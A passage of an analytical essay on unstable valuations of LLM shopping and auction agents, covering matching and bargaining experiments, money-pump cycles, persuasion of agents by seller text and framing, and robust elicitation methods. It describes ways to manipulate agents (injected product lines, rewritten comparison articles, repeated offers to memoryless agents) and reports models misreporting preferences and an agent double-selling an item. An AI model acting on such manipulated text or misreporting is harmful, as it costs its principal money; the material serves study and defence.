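Other recent experiments find that formal rules usually work better than letting agents negotiate freely. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) matched five agents on one side of a market with five on the other. They used GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent's prompt listed the preferences of all ten agents, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would lead to a better match.

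A match is stable if no two agents would rather have each other than the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents instead talked in randomly assigned pairs for up to 30 rounds, the rate was never above 60%. Letting agents choose whom to talk to worked better, and in a few settings it did as well as deferred acceptance, but the results varied widely.

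The models also reported their true rankings more often than people did. In two of the settings taken from an earlier human experiment, an average of 95% of agents reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people. Under random serial dictatorship, where agents take turns in a random order to receive their favourite remaining option, 99 to 100% did. The agents submitted full rankings in advance, so this result didn't depend on a step-by-step OSP format.

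However, strategy-proofness didn't reliably predict honesty. Top trading cycles is a strategy-proof rule that lets participants trade their priorities. Gemini was usually honest 70 to 90% of the time under this rule, less often than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles than under the modified rule. Both models often lied under the "Boston" rule, where ranking honestly can lead to a worse match, and lying often got them better matches.

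The models may have been honest partly because they recognised the mechanisms from textbooks. They sometimes named the mechanism or mentioned dominant strategies in their reasoning, although neither appeared in the prompts. They might be less honest under a custom rule with no published analysis.

Calling the participants job seekers and companies also lowered the honesty rate by about four percentage points on average, compared with calling them students and schools or parents and nurseries. The preferences and rules were the same, so the job-market wording must have changed how the models played. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.2.

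*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two Llama models on bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent valued them in reverse. Splitting both goods equally gives a total value of 300, while giving each agent all of the good it values more gives 400.

In free conversation, Llama 3.1 8B reached a recorded agreement in 90% of 30 trials and Llama 4 Scout in 93%. A fixed format for offers and acceptances raised both rates to 100%. Much of the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B came from better record-keeping, since the software had missed agreements in two of its three apparent failures.

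The value of the agreements rose only for Scout, from 76% of the maximum to about 83%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at around 75%, no better than an equal split, but reached 78% when software also checked each message against the rules. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. This task can't show whether structure helps, because a coding error gave every condition the same instructions.

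The study also included the sealed auction described earlier, in which Scout always bid its assigned value of 90 and the smaller model almost never did. Both still won every time, because even the lowest bid, 75, was above the next-highest value, 65. An auction can therefore produce the right winner without revealing bidding errors that would matter against closer competition.

### Honest about which value?

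All these designs make it easier to see that honesty is the best strategy, but they don't help an agent work out what an item is worth to its principal. If the principal would pay $10 and the agent estimates $13, telling the agent that honest bidding is safe encourages it to bid $13. An agent with the same estimate and a habit of bidding $3 below its estimate would have bid the right amount by accident.

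The auction format can also change the valuation. Bidders state a price in a sealed auction, while in a clock auction they repeatedly choose whether to stay or leave as the price rises. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the average value people stated for a long shot was nearly three times what their choices implied. An honest bidder with that pattern could bid £18 in a sealed auction and leave a clock auction at £7. Some models also price long shots higher than their choices suggest, so switching from sealed bids to a clock could change who wins even if everyone understands the rules.

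The clock auction has a further weakness if the agent re-estimates its value at every price. Suppose an item is worth $10 to the principal, but each call to the model produces a valuation of $7 or $13 with equal probability. In a sealed auction, the agent values the item once and bids that amount. In a clock auction, it leaves the first time the price exceeds its latest valuation.

With $1 steps, the agent always stays in through $7. At each price from $8 to $13, it has a 50% chance of leaving. To remain in the auction at $10, it must get the high valuation at $8, $9 and $10, which has a probability of 1/8. Smaller steps lower this probability because the agent must get the high valuation at more prices.

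| Format | Chance of staying in at $10 | Average bid or exit price |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | 50% | $10.00 |
| Clock with $1 steps | 12.5% | $8.98 |
| Clock with 50-cent steps | 1.6% | $8.00 |
| Clock with 25-cent steps | 0.02% | $7.50 |

In a clock auction, a low valuation at any price removes the agent for good, while a high one only keeps it in until the next price. The more decisions the agent makes, the closer it comes to always acting on its lowest valuation. Guo's bound on prompt reversals includes this risk because it grows with the number of decisions. A bidder with a value of $25 makes about 50 decisions in a clock auction with 50-cent steps, but only one in a sealed-bid auction.

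This calculation assumes that the valuation varies independently from call to call. If the error comes from a phrase that stays in the agent's instructions throughout, every call may give the same wrong figure, and then the clock does no extra harm. The price in the prompt could also push valuations upwards, and the agent might then stay in the auction too long.

In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 can safely stay in at $6 only if they will leave by the time the price reaches $10. An agent whose valuation might jump to $14 in a later call can't rely on that. Zhang describes a stricter version of obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) that doesn't require participants to plan their future decisions. A single take-it-or-leave-it price meets this standard, but the seller has to choose the price without learning from the bidding.

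This problem didn't arise in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, because every clock prompt repeated the bidder's value. A business could likewise choose a value before the auction and include it in every prompt. But then deciding whether to stay in only requires comparing the current price with that value, which ordinary software can do without a language model.

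## What can others gain from an agent whose valuations shift?

If a business doesn't fix its agent's valuation in advance, the valuation depends on the text the agent reads when it decides, and the business writes only some of that text. In an online purchase, the business writes the instructions, the platform controls the order and layout of the offers, and the seller writes the product description. All three can shift the agent's valuation, and they have different reasons to do so.

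The principal can sometimes gain by giving its own agent a false figure, though not in a truthful auction. Suppose a lamp is worth $20 to the buyer, the seller would accept $12, and the two agents settle halfway between the figures in their prompts. A buyer who writes $20 in the prompt pays $16, while one who writes $15 pays $13.50. But if the seller's minimum is $17, the second buyer's agent walks away from a lamp its principal would have been glad to buy.

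A seller wants the agent to value its product more or a rival's product less. A platform that takes a commission gains from higher prices, and one that sells advertising gains if the top slot reliably brings sales. All of them can benefit from a single shifted valuation at the moment of purchase. But if an agent's prices and choices contradict each other, a trading partner can take its money and give it nothing in return.

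### The exploitation cycle

The money pump from the early gamble experiments could also work on an agent. Suppose the agent prices a risky gamble at $6 and a safe one at $4, but will swap the risky one for the safe one. A trader who owns both gambles can make three trades with it.

| Trade | Agent's cash afterwards | Agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $10 | Nothing |
| Buys the risky gamble for $6 | $4 | Risky gamble |
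| Swaps it for the safe gamble | $4 | Safe gamble |
| Sells the safe gamble for $4 | $8 | Nothing |

The agent has lost $2, although every trade matched its stated prices and choices. The trader has both gambles back and can start again.

An agent with stable values can't lose money this way. It pays at most what the risky gamble is worth to it, swaps that gamble for the safe one only if the safe one is worth at least as much to it, and sells the safe one for no less than its value. It therefore gets back at least what it paid.

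The trader also has to control the form of each question, asking the agent for a price, then a choice, then another price. If the agent had to price the swap instead of choosing, it would demand $2 to give up the risky gamble, based on its own valuations, and the trader would make no profit.

The agent must also be willing to *buy* the risky gamble at the price it named. Many experiments ask for selling prices, and people usually want more for something they own than they would pay for it. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment in which 175 people traded a long shot and a safe bet in 33 small markets. In the first round, the middle asking price for the long shot averaged £5.40, but the middle bid averaged only £3.75. The middle asking price for the safe bet was roughly £3.30.

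Based on asking prices alone, a trader could expect to make about £2.10 per cycle. But someone who pays £3.75 for the long shot and sells the safe bet for £3.30 loses only about 45 pence, and a small transaction fee could make the cycle unprofitable for the trader. The gamble experiment on language models also asked for selling prices, so the reversals it found don't show how much a trader could make.

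### What happened when people lost money

The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript saw the problem before the first cycle was over. He had agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, and as soon as the experimenter offered to swap it for the safe bet, he said, "I'm losing money." He then sold the safe bet for 401 points, which left him down 149. The contradiction was harder to fix, because he would have had to either price the long shot below 400 points, which he thought was too low, or choose it over the safe bet, which he didn't want to do.

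Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, put people through such trades with real money. Braga (2003) describes the design in *Preference Reversal*. Participants began with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced every bet. In one group, the experimenters then ran the cycle of trades once for each pair on which a participant had reversed. Afterwards, everyone repeated all the tasks.

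| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cycle | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Without the cycle | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Losing money seems to have reduced the number of reversals, since it barely fell in the other group. The price gaps shrank in both groups, so practice may account for much of that change. A warning had less effect than the losses. Before the first run, the first group was told that the experimenters could make any trade consistent with a participant's answers, yet this group still reversed more often than the other.

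Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, applied more pressure by presenting one pair of bets at a time and repeating the cycle until the person's prices agreed with their choice. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Only five of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. But nobody in this experiment played a bet, and as Braga points out, participants could protect themselves by giving matching answers, whatever they preferred.

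Loomes and colleagues note that most people meet a transparent money pump only in confidence tricks. Their experimental markets had no money pumps, and six rounds of buying and selling did little to reduce reversals. When choices were compared with selling prices, 49 of the 175 participants made the classic reversal in the first round and 42 in the last, while the number making the opposite reversal rose from 10 to 19. With buying prices, the number making the classic reversal rose from 39 to 41.

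In an earlier experiment by Cox and Grether, the usual excess of classic reversals disappeared when people sold bets in repeated auctions for real money. However, their asking prices also moved towards the previous market price, even though that price was no evidence of what a bet was worth to them. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect and suspect that it explains part of the improvement. A trading partner might therefore shift valuations just by displaying prices.

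*Preference Reversals*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, reanalysed existing data and found that incentives to state true values brought people's choices closer to the prices they stated. With such incentives, a model with stable preferences and random errors explained the behaviour well. The evidence therefore conflicts on how much ordinary incentives help people, but it consistently shows that people quickly learn to avoid a cycle that visibly costs them money.

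### An agent that forgets its losses

A language model answering in stateless calls lacks the memory that helped those people. Unless the software adds a record of past trades to the prompt, the second cycle looks the same to the model as the first. The agent in the example could repeat the cycle three times, dropping from $10 to $4, and would stop only because it could no longer afford the risky gamble. We can't infer from the experiments on people whether a model that saw its past trades would recognise the pattern.

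A trader can exploit an agent that has no memory even if its valuations vary only at random. The agent from the previous section values an item at $7 or $13 with equal probability on each call. If it owns the item, a trader can keep offering to buy it for $7.50 until a call produces the low valuation and the agent sells. The trader can then keep offering to sell it back for $12.50 until a call produces the high valuation and the agent buys. Each trade takes two attempts on average, and the agent loses $5 per round trip.

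The trader profits by asking repeatedly and acting only on the answers that suit them. The wording doesn't need to change, so this isn't a preference reversal. A human seller would probably become suspicious after several identical offers, but an agent that starts afresh each time has no record of them.

### Measuring the exposure

The money-pump index, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures how vulnerable a buyer is to such trades. It compares what someone bought at one set of prices with what they bought at another. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) illustrates it with a buyer who chooses different baskets of the same three goods.

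On the first occasion, the buyer pays 11 for basket 1, although basket 2 would have cost 8. This suggests that having basket 1 instead of basket 2 was worth at least 3 to them. Prices then change. The buyer now pays 9 for basket 2, although basket 1 would have cost 7, so having basket 2 instead was apparently worth at least 2. A trader could charge 3 to upgrade the buyer from basket 2 to basket 1 and another 2 to upgrade them back again. The index divides this profit by the buyer's total spending:

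(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 0.25

For a longer cycle of purchases, let pₖ be the prices on occasion k and xₖ the basket bought, with the last purchase followed by the first. The index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

where pₖ·xₖ is the cost of basket xₖ at prices pₖ. A cycle counts only if the buyer could have afforded the next basket on every occasion, and at least one of those baskets was strictly cheaper than the one they bought.

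Kader's buyer makes a third purchase, which creates two more cycles with indices of 0.125 and 0.20. The average index over all three cycles is about 0.19. Averaging over every cycle becomes difficult with more data, because 25 purchases contain over a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader's method estimates the average from a random sample of cycles and takes seconds on the supermarket records of 396 households with contradictory purchases.

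For a language model, the index depends on which prompts the records come from. An agent's purchases might be consistent within each of two prompts but contradictory between them. The index would then be zero for each prompt alone, and the exposure would appear only in the combined record. A positive index doesn't prove that the agent is at fault, since the principal's needs may have changed between purchases.

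The index also measures how much a trader could extract, which may be far more than anyone actually does, because someone has to find the contradiction and arrange the trades. For most shopping agents, a seller who influences one purchase is a more realistic threat.

### What moves a shopping agent

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials on a test shopping site. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in its cart. The researchers' software altered the pages before the agent read them, in some trials adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

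The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. The last column comes from trials where the two products had equal ratings and prices.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line | Extra line, products matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
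| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o4-mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |

Of the four effects in people, only the extra line's was statistically significant. With a sample of 30 people, modest effects of the other three features could easily go undetected, but effects as large as most of the models' would have been hard to miss.

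A strong response to price or ratings isn't necessarily a mistake, though Cherep and colleagues describe the models as strongly biased. The prompt in their trials didn't specify what the user wanted, and most users would presumably prefer a cheaper or better-rated product. The people in the study hardly responded to either, but that doesn't make them better shoppers. Responding to order is different, because a product's position gives the agent no information about the product. GPT-4.1 Nano's choices depended almost entirely on order, so whoever arranges the page can largely determine what it buys.

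Some of the extra lines change the offer itself. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" improves it, and a no-returns policy makes it worse. Another line says the product is the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which is useful information if true. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and then the best-seller line. Part of the average effect is therefore a sensible response to information, although the product page was the agents' only source for it.

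Five models, including the first three in the table, shifted by more than 50 points when the products were matched. A shift that large must start below 50% and end above it, so on average the extra line changed which product the model favoured. If the line carries no real information, this would be a preference reversal.

The user's instructions could override the seller's text. When the prompt said the user distrusted expert recommendations, expert endorsements had almost no effect. When it said the user valued them highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and ratings. This nearly all-or-nothing response to a single sentence could serve a user badly if they cared about both expert opinion and price.

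### Persuasion in newer tests

Some newer experiments test empty praise separately from facts. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools, one of which had a marketing-style description. Superlatives raised that tool's share of choices from an even split to 85% across four models, appeals to authority raised it to 71%, and mentions of popularity raised it to 62%. Claude was the exception, staying within three points of an even split for each kind of language. In a separate test, adding a checkable specification raised a tool's share by 40 points for one model and 28 for another. Agents should respond to specifications, so a test that lumped them together with superlatives would overstate how much empty praise sways agents.

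The distinction is clearest when the task has a correct answer. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), models judged academic papers with added details such as a prestigious affiliation. These details reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by as much as 32.5%. Relying on a famous laboratory's name led the model to wrong answers here, even though it might be weak evidence of quality.

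Third-party comparison articles can also influence an agent. Many shopping assistants rely on them, and neither the buyer nor the seller appears to control them. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) introduces FramingBench, which rewrites such articles using 19 techniques from advertising and communication research while leaving the product specifications unchanged. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, changed their rankings. Across ten product types, the strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

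These changes violate description invariance if only the specifications matter. But a reader could reasonably give some weight to an honest reviewer's enthusiasm, because it may reflect experience that the specifications leave out. A paid article can use the same language, which makes it hard for the agent to tell the two apart. A seller who can influence the article doesn't need access to the agent's instructions or the platform's page to shift the agent's valuation.

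Some models are much easier to exploit than others. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, but Claude Opus never did. A seller's potential gain therefore depends on which models its customers use.

### Stable tastes can be profitable too

An agent can be predictable without contradicting itself. *PriceBench* gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, based on 179 real properties in New York, and estimated what drove their bookings. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, but in very different ways.

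On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. A booking site that supplied the agent and earned a 15% commission would make about $22 more per night by using Phi-4 Mini, without writing anything misleading.

Hotels could also profit from knowing an agent's tastes. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were roughly indifferent to price up to about $200, then became much less likely to book. A hotel charging $150 could therefore raise its price to $195 and lose few bookings from these models. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five large hotel chains to otherwise similar independent hotels. That number fell to seven after controlling for neighbourhood, so part of the apparent brand preference was a preference for location. Models from the same developer had no more similar brand preferences than models from different developers.

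Changing the prompt altered the dollar estimates, sometimes by a large amount, but did not reverse the preferences. Adding a mild client persona raised the value that Gemma2 9B placed on an extra review point from $70 to $215. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering lowered its figure from $1,020 to $147. Whoever writes the persona or the reasoning instructions can therefore change how much the agent will pay for quality.

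### What live markets have shown

Shopping agents are now common enough for such effects to matter. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, which verifies these agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in their traffic. Platforms also control which agents can access them. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents.

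PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. This shows that conversation alone can cost an agent's principal money, but not that the agent's valuations changed. The agent may have valued the PlayStation correctly and still accepted a bad reason to give it away.

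Anthropic's Project Deal offers better data on prices. Once the market opened, its agents traded employees' belongings without consulting the owners. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one determined which goods changed hands. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000, or about $22 each. In markets that mixed two models, sellers using the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item than those using Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less.

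The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. A principal whose agent has unstable valuations could also miss a disadvantage, because they can't tell from the final price alone whether a different wording would have produced a better one. But the price differences could have come from bargaining skill, so they aren't evidence that anyone exploited a shifting valuation.

Agents can also cause losses unrelated to their valuations. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, one agent promised its tablet to a buyer for $27, offered it to another buyer as a backup, and then completed its side of both sales. With GPT-5.4 excluded, 38.8% of completed transactions involved a failure under ordinary instructions and 35.6% under adversarial ones. A marketplace that counted every bad deal as a sign of unstable preferences would overestimate how unstable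 those preferences are.

There is also little evidence on how one agent's errors affect a wider market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading systems, found no study measuring how much a compromised agent moves a market where other language models trade.

To show that a preference reversal made an agent lose money in real use, someone would have to show the same agent the same offers with different wording and record what it paid. Platforms are well placed to run this test because they already control the pages that agents read. They would also learn from it which wording makes agents spend the most.

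## How can valuations be elicited more reliably?

The simplest way to keep a page from shifting an agent's valuation is to set the valuation before the agent reads the page. A business can ask a model once what a lamp is worth to it and store the answer, so the seller can no longer raise the figure with flattering text.

The drawback is that a stored figure doesn't reflect new information. If the seller's page reveals that the lamp needs rewiring, the business should pay less. One compromise is to include the facts from the page in the valuation prompt but leave out the seller's wording. The seller would fill in a form with the lamp's size, condition and return terms, and the buyer's software would write the valuation question. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes a similar separation for AI agents that sell advice. Their reports may influence the decision, but no adviser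 may influence the evaluation that sets its own payment.

Telling a model to be rational does little to help. Bini and colleagues told twelve older models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, which raised rational answers to questions about preferences by only 4.3%. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement, and adding a summary of the biases to avoid cut rational answers by about 29%.

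### Averaging and fitting

If no single wording deserves trust, a business can average over several. The answers vary for two reasons: each wording shifts them, and repeated calls with the same wording differ by chance. Let w be the standard deviation between wordings and c the standard deviation between calls. With m wordings and k calls for each, the standard error of the average is

√(w²/m + c²/(mk))

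Suppose the standard deviation of valuations is $6 across wordings (w) and $10 across repeated calls with the same wording (c). A hundred calls with one wording give a standard error of $6.08, nearly all of it due to the wording. Splitting the hundred calls evenly among ten wordings reduces it to $2.14. When the question compares two options, presenting them in each order equally often cancels the effect of position.

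A small standard error shows only that another set of similar wordings would give a similar average. Suppose a lamp is worth $20 to its owner, but all ten wordings mention its $40 list price and the average is $26. More wordings of that kind would shrink the standard error but leave the average near $26. The average also depends on the mix of wordings. If half produce $7 and half produce $13, the average is $10, but if eight out of ten produce $7 and the other two produce $13, it is $8.20. The model's answers don't show which mix represents the owner.

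A more elaborate kind of averaging finds the set of values closest to all of a model's answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did with thousands of choices. Those answers can contradict each other, as they did for the two hotel rooms from earlier. When asked about each room separately, the model valued them at $300 and $330, a difference of $30. When it compared the offers directly, it favoured the second by $15 although that room cost $50 more, which implies a difference in value of $65.

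No two room values fit all three answers. With each answer weighted equally, the closest fit is $288.33 and $341.67, which is off by $11.67 on every answer. After subtracting the list prices of $200 and $250, the second room is ahead by $3.33. If the analyst gives the direct comparison half as much weight as the other answers, the first room is ahead by $2.50. The fit always favors one room, but here which one depends on a weight the analyst chose. As Ford and colleagues point out, making more calls doesn't remove this kind of discrepancy.

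### Turning contradictory answers into a ranking

Some methods handle inconsistent answers by declaring ties. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, wanted a car's voice assistant to judge which objects a driver would need, such as an umbrella for a walk in the rain. They ask the model about every pair of objects in both orders. If the model picks the same object both times, that object ranks higher, and if its answers differ, the two are tied.

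These comparisons can still form a cycle. To remove cycles, the method draws an arrow from each object to every object it beats or ties with. If you can follow arrows from one object to another and back, both go into the same group, and the method treats everything in a group as tied. The groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle between groups would have merged them. If A, B and C form a cycle and each of them beats D, the result is a three-way tie above D.

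The weakness is that one wrong answer can merge many objects into a tie. If a model ranks 40 objects perfectly, except that the worst beats the best, the arrows lead from the best down to the worst and back to the best, so all 40 are tied. A simpler method gives each object a point for every win and half a point for every tie. The same mistake would then tie the top two objects with each other and the bottom two with each other, and leave the rest of the order intact.

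Karnysheva and colleagues tested several methods on 40 objects in 23 situations, using models from 2023. They compared the results with the preferences of an imagined user, who sorted the objects into three to four groups on average. The table shows the share of the user's strict preferences that each method reproduced, and the method's overall distance from the user's preferences. A reversed pair adds 1 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one of the two rankings adds 0.5.

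| Method and model | Groups | Strict preferences reproduced | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle grouping, GPT-4 | 2.0 | 14% | 170.7 |
| Cycle grouping, Llama 2 | 1.0 | 1% | 176.9 |
| Points for wins, GPT-4 | 24.5 | 85% | 241.5 |
| Rating each object alone, GPT-4 | 4.0 | 67% | 191.6 |

Cycle grouping had the lowest overall distance for every model, and Karnysheva and colleagues recommend it where ties matter as much as strict preferences. The Llama 2 result gives reason to doubt that advice. Cycle grouping put nearly all the objects into a single group, leaving almost no preferences between them, and still had a lower distance than the other methods. The measure penalizes a false tie half as heavily as a reversal, so a method can do well by declaring almost everything tied.

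Cycle grouping also does not help if a model ranks sales leads in one order when recommending them and in the reverse order when pricing them, because neither ranking contains a cycle.

### Rankings that hold under every prompt

Karnysheva and colleagues count a preference only if it holds when the order changes. This rule could be extended to count a preference only if it holds under every admissible prompt. Economists developed such a criterion for people whose choices depend on framing.

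In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a choice by the set of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect anyone's judgement of the options. Examples are the order of a list and the default option. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition and the other options.

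Suppose three prompts give these rankings of three job offers:

| Prompt | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Plain description | A, B, C |
| Same facts as risks | B, A, C |
| Structured record | A, B, C |

The criterion ranks A and B above C but leaves A and B unranked. An average would have put A first. An agent using the criterion can drop C on its own but has to ask its principal about A and B.

Such a ranking cannot be circular. Suppose it placed A above B, B above C and C above A. If the model were offered all three, it could never choose B, because A is available, or C, because B is available, or A, because C is available. But it has to choose one of them, so the ranking cannot be circular.

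Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion also protects its user from money pumps. The trader in the earlier example relied on an agent that priced the risky gamble higher but chose the safe one. The criterion does not rank these gambles, so an agent that trades only when it has a clear preference would refuse the swap. It would also refuse some swaps its principal would have welcomed.

The criterion also never overrules a choice. If the model picks an option under some admissible prompt, the criterion won't rank any other available option above it. Every other rule with this property ranks the same pairs or fewer, so any more complete ranking would overrule some of the model's choices.

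Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar model in *(A, f)*, where A is a set of options and f is a frame. Their ranking places x above y if the person chooses x from that pair in every frame, and it ignores choices from larger menus. GPT-4o-mini moved the bootcamp graduate from "phone screen" to "hold" once "auto-reject" became an option. If it chose "phone screen" in every frame when offered only the first two options, Salant and Rubinstein's ranking would put "phone screen" higher, while Bernheim and Rangel's would leave the two unranked because it also counts the choice from the larger menu.

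Salant and Rubinstein also show why it is useful to record the frame along with the choice. If an agent always books the first acceptable hotel on a list, it will book each acceptable hotel under some order of the list. It would then look indifferent among them to someone who saw only its bookings, but recording the order of each list as well would reveal the rule.

Both models depend on someone deciding which features are mere framing. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if someone else took over the decision. By this test, a car's color is part of the option, but the time at which a person chooses is part of the framing. They also let an analyst exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, provided the analyst justifies each exclusion. *Decisions with Endogenous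 Frames*, a reply to both papers, argues that frames also matter for welfare. That objection has less force for a delegated purchase, because the principal stays in the hotel room but never sees the agent's prompt.

"Never chosen" is too strict for a language model if taken literally. Suppose a model prefers A to B but chooses B by mistake 1% of the time. Over ten prompts with 15 calls each, it has a 78% chance of choosing B at least once, which would erase the ranking. In practice, one has to use a statistical threshold to test whether each prompt reliably favours A. Even then, adding prompts can only remove rankings, so a single odd wording on the admissible list can remove all of them. A preference that holds under every wording may also still not be the principal's. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about equating what people choose with what is good for them, and here the agent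 is choosing, not the principal.

### Bidding with a range of values

A valuation can also be reported as a range to preserve its uncertainty. Suppose the admissible prompts produce valuations of an item from $6 to $10 for one agent and from $7 to $8 for its rival. The first agent's principal might value the item more than the rival does ($10 against $7) or less ($6 against $8), so the ranges don't determine who should win. If the first range were $9 to $12, its lowest value would exceed the rival's highest, so the first agent should win and neither range would need narrowing.

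*Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) studies bidders who know only a range for an item's value, such as $6 to $10. "Knightian" refers to uncertainty without known probabilities, so these bidders can't simply bid the average. They prefer one result to another only if it is better for every value they consider possible.

A bidder that has only a range of values for an item, say $6 to $10, has no best bid in a second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is $8, a bid of $10 wins the item, which is good if it is worth $10 and bad if it is worth $6. A bid of $6 loses it, so neither bid is better for every possible value. This is a sound version of the worry behind Guo's theorem, because the proof that honest bidding is always best assumes the bidder has a single value v to report.

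Some bids, which economists call dominated, are still clearly mistaken. Bidding $5 instead of $6 makes a difference only if the highest rival bid falls between them, and then the agent misses a purchase that would have been worthwhile at every value in its range. Bidding above $10 makes a difference only if the agent wins at a price higher than every value in its range. If both agents avoid dominated bids, the first bids between $6 and $10 and the rival between $7 and $8.

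That limits how badly the auction can go. In the worst case, the item is worth $10 to the first agent's principal and $7 to the rival's, but the first agent bids $6 and loses, so the item creates $7 of value instead of $10. The first agent can also overbid, winning with a bid of $10 when the item is worth $6 to its principal and $8 to the rival's, which creates $6 of value instead of $8. So the auction always achieves at least 70% of the best possible value.

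The same reasoning works for any pair of bidders whose ranges run from 1 − δ to 1 + δ times some central figure. The winner's true value is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the winning bid, and the losing bid is at least the same fraction of the loser's true value. Since the winning bid is the higher of the two, the auction achieves at least

((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))²

of the best possible value. This is 67% if values are uncertain by 10% either way, and 82% if they are uncertain by 5%. For auctions of several identical items, Chiesa and colleagues prove that the worst case is very good and that hardly any improvement on it is possible.

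An earlier paper, *Knightian Auctions* (2011), shows that letting bidders submit their whole range severely limits what an auction can guarantee. If the rules make it always best to report the range honestly, then with n bidders they can guarantee only about 1/n of the best possible value. Giving the item to a random bidder does as well on average. A range is therefore more useful inside the buyer's own software, which can turn it into a single bid, than on the auction's bidding form.

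How the software does this matters a great deal when many different items are for sale at once. In *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove that VCG guarantees very little of the best possible value if bidders merely avoid dominated strategies. In a companion paper, *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization* (2014), they prove that VCG performs very well in the same auctions if bidders minimise regret, which is the most they could have gained by bidding differently.

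The rule is easy to apply with one item. Suppose an agent values the item at between $6 and $10. If it bids b dollars, it can miss a gain of up to 10 − b or take a loss of up to b − 6. Bidding the midpoint, $8, minimizes the larger of these two amounts, and neither can then exceed $2.

All these guarantees assume that the range contains the true value. If the lamp is worth $20 to its owner, but the prompts that mention a $40 list price produce valuations of $24 to $28, no bidding rule will recover the $20.

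### Asking the principal

The owner can supply that figure, but people have limited patience for questions. An auction of six different items has 63 possible bundles, and a bidder might value each differently. Two research groups have used language models to answer most of the questions on a person's behalf.

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy that keeps a list of bundle values. The auctioneer calculates an allocation and prices from these lists, then checks whether every bidder is satisfied. If a bidder isn't, their proxy updates its list, usually by asking another question, and the auctioneer repeats the calculation and check.

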